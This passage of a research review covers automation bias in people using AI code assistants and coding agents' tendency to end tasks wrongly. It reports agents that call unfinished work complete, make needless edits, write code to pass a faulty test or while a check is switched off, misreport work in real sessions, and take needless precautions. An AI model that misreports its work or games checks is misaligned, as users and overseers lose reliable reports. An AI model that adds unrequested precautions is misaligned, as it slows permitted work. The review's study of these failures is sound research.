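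Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. In the 19 cases with a countdown, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without one. If the cases are treated as independent, the gap is only about 1.35 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it.

The evidence that hurry increased reliance on the AI is firmer. If I is the expert's own first estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the final one, the researchers measured reliance as

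|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

An expert who first said 20, saw the AI's 40 and settled on 30 would score 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so an expert who moved from 20 to 10 after seeing the AI's 40 would still score 0.25, despite moving away from the AI's advice.

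Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same data with a statistical model that does take direction into account. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

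Relying more on the AI under time pressure can be reasonable. Giving good, independent advice about half the weight is generally rational, and the countdown made the experts' own estimates worse while the AI's stayed the same, so it made sense to lean on the AI somewhat more. The harm comes when the AI is wrong and the person has no time to find out. In earlier research, one experiment found more dependence on automation under time pressure and another found less. The researchers acknowledge that a countdown on each image is unlike a backlog of work. It also does not measure what people do when they could take longer but would rather move on.

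Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its size and duration vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. They also say that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. This fits the simulator participants who formed a view of the gauge routine and kept to it. They cite a study in which clinicians who had worked with AI for three months became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without it. If users of agents lose skill in the same way, they will catch fewer errors when they do check.

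### From a cockpit aid to an agent

The aid in Skitka's simulator issued short instructions and the gauge routine had a green light, but neither gave reasons. An AI agent's completion report may explain why its change is correct, list the tests that passed and describe the problems it solved. The flight experiments do not show how such an argument affects checking. Skitka's imagined engine fire suggests that people use contrary evidence well when they can see it, but an agent chooses what goes into its report, so it may leave such evidence out.

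The simulators also made verification unusually easy. The gauges were always accurate, worked independently of the aid, and could be read at a glance. People still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. A user of a coding agent often has no comparable reference and must first devise a test or work out what the code should do.

Skitka's aid was right on 88 of 100 events, so following it was also usually a good policy. An agent's announcement that it has finished can be much less informative. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved the task in only 44 percent of its runs, so its submissions could not help a user tell successful runs from failed ones. Jarmak recommends treating an agent's report only as notice that the work is ready for checking, and counting the task as complete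 only when independent evidence confirms it.

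## Programmers using code-completion assistants

Before agents became common, programmers mostly used generative AI through code-completion assistants, which suggest the next piece of code as the programmer types. GitHub released the best-known one, Copilot, in 2021. It showed its suggestion in grey at the cursor, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it or kept typing to reject it. Such an assistant doesn't run tests or report that a job is done, so studies of it cover only the user's side of mutual momentum. The early studies also used models far weaker than today's, so their error rates are out of date. But their participants had to choose whether to examine a piece of generated code right away or carry on, and users of agents still face that choice.

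### Acceleration and exploration

In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, use Copilot on tasks such as writing part of a chat server. The programmers switched between two modes. In acceleration mode, they knew what to do next and used Copilot to write the code faster. In exploration mode, they were unsure how to proceed and used Copilot's suggestions to find an approach.

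Programmers in acceleration mode checked suggestions mostly by scanning them. They looked for the function names and control structures they expected, and accepted or rejected a suggestion within moments. One programmer trusted a suggestion more the closer it came to the code they had in mind. Long suggestions broke the programmers' concentration, and the same programmer rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. In exploration mode, programmers were more likely to read the code line by line and look up documentation. They spent a total of 249 minutes in exploration mode and 105 in acceleration mode.

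In acceleration mode, however, programmers spent a larger share of their checking time running the code. Half-finished exploratory code often cannot run, and careful reading took up much of the time in exploration. Programmers who wanted to keep pace therefore still checked the code, but they favoured checks that gave a quick answer.

Programmers can sensibly check a single suggested line by eye, because they can compare it with the version they had in mind before seeing it. This check gets weaker as the suggestion grows beyond what the programmer had planned. An agent that edits three files has usually written a lot of code the user never pictured, so a user who reviews it the same way can compare it only with a general idea of what such code looks like.

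Exploration has a different weakness. People check more slowly but know less about what they are checking. Some participants trusted a function call because it appeared in several of Copilot's alternatives, of which there were up to ten, although these all came from one model and could share a mistake. Another participant never finished the task because Copilot's code had opened a file for reading only. When the program failed to write to the file, the participant spent a long time adding code to fix an unrelated part. Barke and colleagues did not count the errors people overlooked, so their study cannot show which mode lets more defects through.

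### How much time checking takes

Keystroke logs don't show whether a programmer is studying a suggestion or thinking about something else, so Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked the programmers themselves in *Reading Between the Lines*. Twenty-one people from a large organisation each spent at most about 20 minutes on a coding task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their session and assigned one of 12 activities to each stretch between two events, such as when a suggestion appeared and when they accepted it.

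Programmers spent an average of 22.4 percent of session time thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code came second at 14 percent. Shares varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for verification. The 22.4 percent is only a rough measure of verification in the broad sense, because it includes time spent deciding whether a suggestion was wanted at all and excludes testing and debugging, which were labeled separately.

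The programmers also recorded 61 stretches in which they put off thinking about a suggestion, typically accepting it and meaning to check it later. This was often practical because Copilot sometimes wrote a piece of code one line at a time, and an early line could refer to a function it had not yet suggested. Accepted code also appeared in colour, which made it easier to read than the grey preview. On average, deferred suggestions were not longer than the ones programmers checked first.

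In 53 percent of cases, the programmer began checking the deferred suggestion immediately after accepting it. Counting this later work raised the average checking time for such suggestions from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds, so most of the checking happened after acceptance. In the other 47 percent, the programmer did something else next and may or may not have returned to the code later.

Programmers later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they had accepted but put off verifying, but only 18 percent of those they had verified first. They may have found more faults in the unverified code, or knowingly accepted rough code that they planned to rework. Either way, accepting a suggestion is poor evidence that the programmer checked it. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how much accepted code remains after, for example, ten minutes.

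In these short sessions, the deferred code stayed on the screen and the next lines often depended on it, which gave programmers a reason to return to it. Deferral is probably riskier when a user accepts an agent's change and starts on an unrelated request, because the user has no such reminder. This study did not include a second task to test this.

### Insecure code and the belief that it is secure

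Security flaws are a good test of whether programmers check their code, because insecure code often works in normal use. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, 85 percent of them students, up to two hours for six short security-related tasks. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and everyone could search the web. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague.

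| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in C | 21% | 14% |

Over all five tasks, about 19 percent of the answers written with the assistant were secure, compared with 31 percent of those written without it. The abstract calls the assisted code "significantly less secure", a stronger claim than the data support. One person in the unassisted group accounts for seven percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for programming experience, security training and student status, the overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). None of the differences on single tasks was significant after correction for multiple tests.

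On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, agreement with the statement that they had solved the task securely averaged 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, though the 2.0 comes from only two people. On all five tasks, assisted participants with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure answers did.

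One participant took working but insecure code for signing messages, added a missing import, wrote tests, and submitted the answer when it passed them. The participant was not careless, but the tests checked only whether the signing worked, so they didn't reveal the security flaw. Another participant was unsure about a detail of the encryption key but put off checking it: "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

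Other experiments, none of them a direct replication, have used different tools and tasks and have not confirmed that assistants make code less secure. *Lost at C* (2022), a study of 58 students, found that those with an assistant produced at most 10 percent more critical security bugs than those without. In a study of 25 people, Asare and colleagues found that code written with Copilot was more secure on the harder problem, with no effect on the easier one.

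The largest of these experiments suggests, if anything, the opposite. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid one. They scored each working solution from 0 to 5 for avoiding five common weaknesses. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, but the differences were not statistically significant. Passwords were stored insecurely in 40 percent of solutions written without AI and about 19 percent of those written with it. About 95 percent of solutions in every group lacked protection against forged requests, in which a malicious site makes a logged-in user's browser perform an action the user never chose.

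*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 44 professional developers that measured their beliefs as well as security. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot and a different one without it. On the harder task, which required access to a Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without. The average times were 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 minutes without.

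None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew the researchers would assess security. Developers recognised that their code was insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and in 3 of 44 with it. This difference was in the same direction as in the 2022 experiment, but it was not significant. Unjustified confidence was therefore common even when developers wrote code without AI. A separate experiment with 36 programmers examined confidence in defective code written by agents.

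Only two of the developers with Copilot deliberately raised security in their prompts, though asking for a security review would have taken little effort. When Mousavi and colleagues later added such a request to the saved conversations, Copilot corrected an outdated or unspecified encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases. It helped much less with the Gmail task, where it gave no advice on several serious flaws.

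Asking for a review was not always enough either. One of the two developers got the Gmail task working, asked Copilot to review the code for security and received several recommendations, including one about storing credentials safely. The developer then left the task without fixing the flaws. This is almost purely a case of the user wanting to move on, because the developer had asked for the check and seen the advice. But the session had a time limit and the payment did not depend on security, so the developer had little to gain by staying.

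### Feeling faster than the clock shows

Programmers can also misjudge how fast they are working. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this for METR, which evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat function and an agent that can edit files and run commands, so the trial went beyond code completion.

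The developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with it. After the study, they still estimated that AI had shortened them by 20 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes, while they believed it had taken about 80.

The programmers' forecasts for single jobs correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long job from a short one, but they misjudged the effect of the tool. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. The researchers found no clear evidence on whether trading speed for ease contributed to the slowdown.

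The developers kept less than 44 percent of the AI's output, most reported making major changes to the code, and they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing or cleaning it up. Their pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI. These projects have strict reviewers, which gives developers a good reason to check their code before submitting it. The trial is therefore evidence that AI gave developers a false sense of speed, but not that this led them to miss defects. A user with the same false impression might see careful checking as the only thing slowing the work down, but the trial did not test that.

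The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, but it considers the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment probably underestimated the benefit. An outside analysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an average speedup of 6 percent in the new data.

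METR's *February 2026 progress report* adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Working this way also gives developers competing tasks, like the people in the flight simulator who neglected the gauges, whereas programmers using a completion assistant had only one task on the screen.

### Does checking wear people out?

Checking takes effort as well as time. Researchers call this burden verification load, a term that appears alongside fatigue in the subtitle of *When Help Hurts*, a 2026 conference paper by Fan and colleagues. If the load is heavy, users may check less even when they have time.

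*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports an experiment in which programmers had to understand existing Java code, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant increased their workload, regardless of their experience or the size of the code. The paper's explanation is that programmers still have to understand the code and also have to manage the assistant, which includes comparing its answers with their own understanding. Programmers who knew Java well read more efficiently without AI, but the assistant required about as much extra attention from them as from the others.

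This result may not extend to writing code, where the assistant takes over part of the work. In the Gemini experiment, developers with the paid version reported a lower workload than those without AI (33 versus 41 on a standard questionnaire). The researchers did not focus on this difference, and people's reports of their own effort may be as unreliable as their sense of speed. Still, an assistant could plausibly add to the work of understanding code while reducing the work of producing it.

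Interviews suggest that some people keep checking despite the effort because they will have to answer for the result. "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it," says a practitioner quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026). As with the pilots who felt accountable, this does not show that making people accountable would make them as careful.

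Developers can spend a larger share of their time checking code without doing more checking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and they described a move from writing code to supervising it. The survey found a change in the balance between the two activities, but no increase in reviewing. If a developer used to write for four hours and review for one, and now writes for two and reviews for one, reviewing has risen from a fifth of the time to a third, but still takes one hour. If the AI also produces more code in that time, each line gets less attention than before.

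*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of how AI affects creativity in programming, provides the best evidence that programmers don't generally become careless when they use AI. Participants with AI finished the early stages of a task faster and had more time left for verification and debugging. Of the 16 who let the AI write the implementation, 11 spent the verification stage reading the code themselves to judge its quality and make sure it followed their intended approach. Participants without AI checked more often, but for shorter periods.

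These 11 people let the assistant write the code but still checked it in a more demanding way than just running it. The study does not establish how many defects they found, and with only 16 participants, the true share of careful readers could easily be half or nearly nine in ten. They also read the code in a study session, where they could spend the time they saved on the same task. At work, programmers have other requests to spend that time on, and their reviewing habits may change over months of seeing similar code. A more direct test would give programmers a second paid task to start whenever they liked, and measure how much of the saved time they still spent checking the first.

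## Coding agents that stop or act at the wrong point

A programmer using a completion assistant decides when code is finished, whereas an agent decides first and announces it, so if the agent is wrong, the user is told that unfinished work is complete. Benchmarks can measure how often this happens because they grade the work with tests the agent cannot see. They provide the best controlled evidence on the pull toward completion, which is agents' tendency to treat a task as finished whether or not it is.

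These benchmarks test only the agent. The "user" is a script, which in several benchmarks moves on to the next request without comment, like the shop owner who answered "Great, next". Because the script behaves the same way every time, the benchmarks cannot show whether a hurried user makes an agent less careful.

### Changing code that already works

Software maintainers often receive reports of bugs that someone has already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such reports, using a benchmark called FixedBench. For each of 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, they applied the developers' own fix and then gave an agent the report as if the bug were still there. The correct response was to leave the program unchanged, though agents could add tests or edit documentation without penalty.

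The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, all of which now have successors. The agents made undesirable changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases, even though the project's history showed the fix as the latest change and the agents could run the code to check whether the bug was gone.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the program alone.

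| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The last two instructions both asked the agent to check whether the bug existed. Sonnet recognised about equally often under both that the bug was already fixed, in 79.5 and 81.0 percent of runs. The last instruction helped because it made "nothing to fix" a successful way to end the task. The third told the agent to fix the bug after reproducing it, so the agent made some of the needless edits because it was following that instruction.

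Obedience is a weaker explanation for needless edits when the agent received only the bug report. In about a quarter of the runs where Sonnet made a needless edit under this condition, it had explicitly acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. An AI judge labelled these runs, and about a fifth of its labels in a test sample disagreed with a human's. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect.

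### Stopping with time left

Agents also stop before the work is done. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. In one task, the agent built an interpreter for the Lua language and then upgraded it through four later versions of the language. Each request had a time limit of two to four hours and started from the code the agent had left after the previous one.

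The nine models were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7, MiMo 2.6 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus 5.5 did best, but it passed every step of a task in only 18.5 percent of its attempts.

Few of the failures happened because the agents ran out of time. Only 12 percent of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes unused. The researchers examined the agents' completion reports to find out why they had stopped.

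| Completion report on a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Calls the step complete and names no shortcoming | 52% |
| Names failing checks or missing features | 26% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No report | 19% |

The agents in the second row disclosed the gaps but still stopped, with a median of 66 minutes left. Their users would at least know what to look at. Users of the agents in the first row would learn of the problem only by checking.

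Agents also called the step complete and reported no shortcomings in 73 percent of the steps that passed. They were therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to report this after a success as after a failure. Across all models, 65 percent of steps failed, as did 57 percent of those the agent called complete. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative than Grok 4.7's. Opus 5.5 failed 43 percent of all steps and 26 percent of those it called complete, compared with 86 and 82 percent for Grok 4.7.

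A step counted as failed if it missed any check. In the tasks that asked for faster code, 88.2 percent of failed steps produced correct output but did not run faster than the reference solution. An agent that called such a step complete may not have left a bug. The 52 percent therefore overstates how often an agent reported completion despite a defect that would trouble a user.

It is also unclear whether the agents would have succeeded if they had kept going. When the same model passed a step in some attempts and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. More time does not necessarily lead to more work either. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, very short time limits cut agents off, but raising the limit to 600 seconds hardly increased the amount of text that one of the three agents processed on Python tasks.

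### Why an agent's own tests miss its mistakes

According to Zeng and colleagues, agents typically stop once the public tests or their own tests pass. A test checks code against its author's expectations, so it cannot show that those expectations are wrong. Suppose the shop owner wants each customer to use a discount code only once, but the agent takes this to mean once per order. It writes a program that lets a customer reuse the discount code on every new order, and a test that places two orders for the same customer and expects a discount on both. The test passes because it contains the same misreading as the program.

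Qwen 3.8 Max made a similar mistake when it built an email server for Multi-step SWE. It reversed the order of two parts of a command to match a test it had written itself, although the official specification in its workspace gave the correct order. Public tests can also leave large gaps. Fable 5.1's program for laying out web pages passed every public test but got the size of one kind of element wrong. The public tests had only 2 cases for that kind of layout, compared with 22 in the hidden tests.

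Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's own tests reveal in *FEATUREARC*, a benchmark of 73 tasks. In each task, an agent builds a software feature and then extends it, in 2 to 10 stages. It receives each new specification without being told whether its earlier work was correct. They tested ten agents, each built on a different model. Four models were American (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7) and six were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Doubao 2.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Hunyuan 4 Preview, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8).

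In 73.8 percent of stages, the last test the agent ran passed. Only 52.7 percent of these stages also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4 percent for all stages. The share fell to 24.5 percent when the previous stage had failed.

The agents' tests still have some use, because an agent usually keeps editing until they pass. As an invented example, suppose that 100 pieces of work start with 20 slips, where the code does not do what the agent intended, and 20 misreadings, where it does what the agent intended but the intention was wrong. If the agent's tests catch 90 percent of the slips and none of the misreadings, and the agent fixes what they catch, 22 defects remain. The tests have removed nearly half of the defects, but all 100 pieces of work now pass, so a pass cannot help the user find the 22 bad ones. The real benefit may be smaller. Cuadron and Gupta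 (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance that a mistake would get through.

Testing more of the requirements helped only a little in FeatureArc. When an agent's tests exercised every requirement, 54.9 percent of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1 percent when they exercised only some. Wang and colleagues then examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests exercised every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The agents could have found the correct behaviour in all 60, because the specifications stated it explicitly in 34 and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

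The agents also tended to attribute failing tests to unrelated causes or older problems, doing so in 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test. They checked this explanation in only 23 of the 321, by running the same test on the code from before the stage began. Some of the explanations were probably right, since 45.2 percent of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

Mistakes that an agent misses become part of the code it builds on. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so agents could often correct a mistake once they had found it. Cuadron and Gupta reached a similar conclusion with ten models and chains of 20 requests. Agents completed an average of 51 percent of the chains, and 59 percent when they were told each time a request failed verification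 and had one chance to repair the failure.

A second agent may not supply the missing check. When the ten models judged finished code, they were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Seven models accepted at least 77 percent of the wrong code, while the other three rejected at least 41 percent of the correct code.

Agents did better when they checked their work against an independent source of expected results. In one Multi-step SWE task, agents built software for encrypted internet connections. A successful Opus 5.5 run set up an existing test suite for the protocol and fixed the bugs it exposed, while a failed Gemini 4 Argon run tested its work only against one other program. A few such examples cannot prove that the choice of test made the difference, but an outside test suite can expose an agent's misreading that the agent's own tests would repeat.

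### Doing too much and stopping too soon

The agents in FixedBench kept working when they should have stopped, while those in Multi-step SWE stopped too early. Both errors produce a result that looks finished. A bug report usually leads to a code change, so a change looks like the proper response even when the bug is already gone. A request for a large program usually ends with working code and a list of passed tests, so the work can look finished while some requirements are unmet.

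A second experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues helps separate this explanation from a simple urge to edit. In 150 tasks, they applied an incorrect fix written by a weaker model and then gave the agent the original bug report. The code still needed work, but Sonnet 4.6 left it alone in 70.7 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3 percent. The instruction that had prevented needless edits raised these shares to 81.3 and 93.6 percent. Agents with a general urge to edit would have changed the broken code too. Because a plausible-looking fix was already in place, leaving the code alone also produced something that looked finished.

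Poor judgement also explains much of this evidence. Given only the bug report, both models left incorrect code alone more often than correct code, by about 6 percentage points for Sonnet and 17 for GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison is rough, because the second set contained only bugs that the weaker model had failed to fix. Still, the agents do not seem to have been more likely to act when the code needed more work. Poor judgement does not explain why Sonnet sometimes edited code after acknowledging that the bug was gone, so those cases are stronger evidence of a pull toward completion.

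### How training could cause it

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the needless edits come from reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward on practice tasks. Nearly all of these tasks require a code change, so the agent is rarely rewarded for leaving the code alone and has little chance to learn when that is right.

A simple model shows how training could also encourage false claims of success. Suppose a claim of success is true with probability p and then earns a reward R. If it is false, the grader catches it with probability d and imposes a cost C. An honest "not done" earns a. Claiming success pays, on average, when

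pR − (1 − p)dC > a.

If honesty earns nothing and false claims carry no expected cost, so that a = 0 and dC = 0, claiming always pays as long as there is any chance of success. In general, it pays when

p > (a + dC)/(R + dC).

If R = 1, an honest report earns 0.3 and false claims carry no penalty, the agent gains by claiming success whenever its chance of being right is above 30 percent. If the grader catches half of all false claims and deducts 1 for each one it catches, the threshold rises to about 53 percent.

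This model assumes that the agent's report affects its reward, so it fits training in which a person or another AI reads the agent's answer and scores it. If hidden tests alone decide the score, an honest "not done" gets the same score as a false claim that the same code is finished. The model does not describe how any company actually trains its agents.

It also does not by itself explain why agents stop early. Further work that raises the chance of success by Δp is worth Δp × (R + dC), so an agent with time left should continue unless the work has a downside or the agent already estimates p to be close to 1, as it may when its own tests have just passed.

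Experiments on DeepSeek v4 Pro support parts of the model. Researchers asked the agent to speed up a charting program and to submit the result only if it met a time limit. In one run, the agent noted that the automatic test for incorrect charts was switched off, and was about to submit a version that was fast enough but drew the charts incorrectly. When the researchers replayed the run from that point with a notice that the test was back on, the agent no longer submitted the faulty version. The model predicts this change when d rises, although the original behaviour was rare, occurring in 2 of 77 runs.

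In a small programming exercise with a faulty test, DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote code to satisfy that test more often when scoring was all or nothing than when an honest partial result earned some credit. The amount of partial credit made no difference, which the theoretical model does not predict.

Other runs looked more like self-persuasion. When a busy computer made the timings erratic, DeepSeek v4 Pro argued that its program would meet the limit on a quieter machine, and submitted it without any measurement showing this. Switching the automatic test back on did not reduce these submissions. In terms of the model, the agent had overestimated p. The expected penalty for a false claim is (1 − p)dC, which approaches zero as p approaches 1, so even a strict grader does little to deter an agent that has convinced itself it is right.

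Rewards for claiming success cannot explain all of this behaviour. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying to speed up the program after being told that nobody would use the work and that they need not continue, when any claim of success was worthless. Training on tasks with a clear goal may have created a habit of pursuing the goal itself, even when no reward depends on it. These findings come from only a few models and show what can cause such behaviour, but not how often each cause operates.

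### Whether a user's hurry makes an agent check less

No published experiment appears to vary a user's urgency or insistence and measure how much the agent checks its work, although several come close.

The closest study is *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rewrote programming requests using eight tactics that people use to influence colleagues, such as flattery, offers of exchange and pressure, and collected about 180,000 responses from five open-weight models. Wording that stressed urgency was associated with less correct and less secure code. But they didn't measure how carefully the models checked their code, so the models may have written worse code in the first place. The researchers suggest that training on human writing may have linked urgent language with a certain style of response, which would not require a model to feel pressure.

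*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) measured how much agents checked their work when prompts asked for efficiency or certainty, but it did not vary the user's mood. Asking six open-weight models for unusual certainty added a median of 1.75 tool calls after the tests had passed, without making success more likely. Asking for the smallest sufficient change and telling the agent when to stop did not reduce its final checks on clearly specified tasks.

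The stopping rule may have caused failures when the specification was ambiguous. Three of five runs with the rule failed the hidden tests because the agent had not read a requirements file in the project, compared with none of five under the ordinary instructions. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference. If the effect is real, a hurried user would do the most harm when the request is vague, which is also when the agent is most likely to misread it.

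Insistence has had even less direct study. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) has users press an agent to change the email address on an account, in some cases without a valid security code. This tests whether an agent respects a check that someone else set up, whereas a coding agent usually has to decide for itself what to check.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested how agents respond when a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. In six replies each, Claude Code, and the models Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in another program, never went along without mentioning the contradiction. OpenAI's Codex always went along without mentioning it. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own program and in all six in the other program, so the software around a model can matter as much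 as the model. Parikh did not count the checks the agents made, so the results don't show whether the user's insistence made them less careful.

Agents can also come under pressure without a hurried user. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* reports that longer tasks and unreliable tools led travel-planning agents to break more of the user's explicit requirements, even when their plans looked workable. In real sessions, the resulting violations could be mistaken for an effect of the user's hurry.

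### Agents that admit gaps and agents that check too much

The pull toward completion varies greatly between models. In Multi-step SWE, the two Claude models named specific gaps in 68 and 52 percent of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37 percent. The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiMo models also ran in Claude Code, so the surrounding software does not explain the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the reports without knowing which model had written each one, but it may still have been biased towards a familiar style. Even the two Claude models stopped with time left, so often disclosing gaps did not make them finish the work.

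False completion also seems to be much rarer on small tasks. Parikh gave 14 combinations of model and software short jobs in which a shortcut could make unfinished work look complete. In 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, though with so few runs the true rate for any one of them could be as high as about 22 percent. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed an average of 95 percent of requests given one at a time, so they had few occasions to make a false report. These results are consistent with the high rates in Multi-step SWE, and suggest that many false reports on long tasks come from mistakes the agent has not noticed and that deliberate shortcuts are less common. False completion reports do occur in real sessions.

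Some agents do far more checking than their task requires. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, tested Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and four OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. Each task stated a fact that made some precaution unnecessary, for example that an automatic system would run the tests or that the user had already accepted a risk. The agents took needless precautions in 11.2 percent of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 58.7 percent with Opus 5, with the other models in between. (Agents that look for a way around a blocked command overdo things in a more dangerous way.)

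Agents were particularly likely to keep checking when nobody had told them how much was enough. When a task stated a limit, such as how many times to repeat a test, they exceeded it in 26.4 percent of runs on average. When the researchers removed the limit, the agents did at least that much checking in 78.5 percent of runs.

This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to stop as soon as possible. It fits better with the evidence on agents' own tests, because repeating a passing test takes effort but cannot expose a misread requirement. Weinberger and Hozez saw one agent run a passing set of tests six more times. The amount of checking is thus a poor guide to its quality, and a long list of checks in a completion report may reassure a user more than it should.

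Needless precautions also annoy developers. Luo and colleagues had 20 developers rate finished runs that had all passed the hidden tests. The developers rated runs with needless precautions 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale, and would have accepted 38 percent of them unchanged, compared with 78 percent of the others. Those ratings were reasonable, but if agents were trained on ratings like these, they might learn to skip useful checks too, because a user who sees only a correct result cannot easily tell which checks made it correct.

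## Completion reports that the record does not support

Real coding sessions lack the hidden tests that benchmarks use to check an agent's work, so researchers compare what the agent told its user with the log of the files it edited, the commands it ran and the output it got back. Their findings are mainly about the agent rather than the user.

Tang and colleagues collected their 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories in which developers had published their conversations with agents. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed each point where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half the entries because the conversation did not support them, leaving the 16,118 episodes. Two experts examined 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be real problems.

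Misreporting was the third most common of seven kinds of problem, at 22.58 percent of these episodes. Ignoring an explicit instruction and misreading what the developer wanted were more common. In one case, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that 10 of 10 items were in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because its database had no column for one.

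Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers' objections became rarer per message, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. That does not mean false reports became more common. If, hypothetically, objections fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share about misreporting rose from 20 to 25 percent, objections to false reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages. Misreporting was also more common in command-line tools than in code editors (26.66 versus 20.36 percent of episodes), and the command-line sessions came mostly from later months. The rise was not statistically significant within either type of tool.

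### Admitted claims and ordinary reports

Objections cannot show how often agents make unsupported claims that nobody questions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore studied two separate collections of reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. Both came from the public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SWE-chat*. Tang and colleagues took part of their data from the same dataset.

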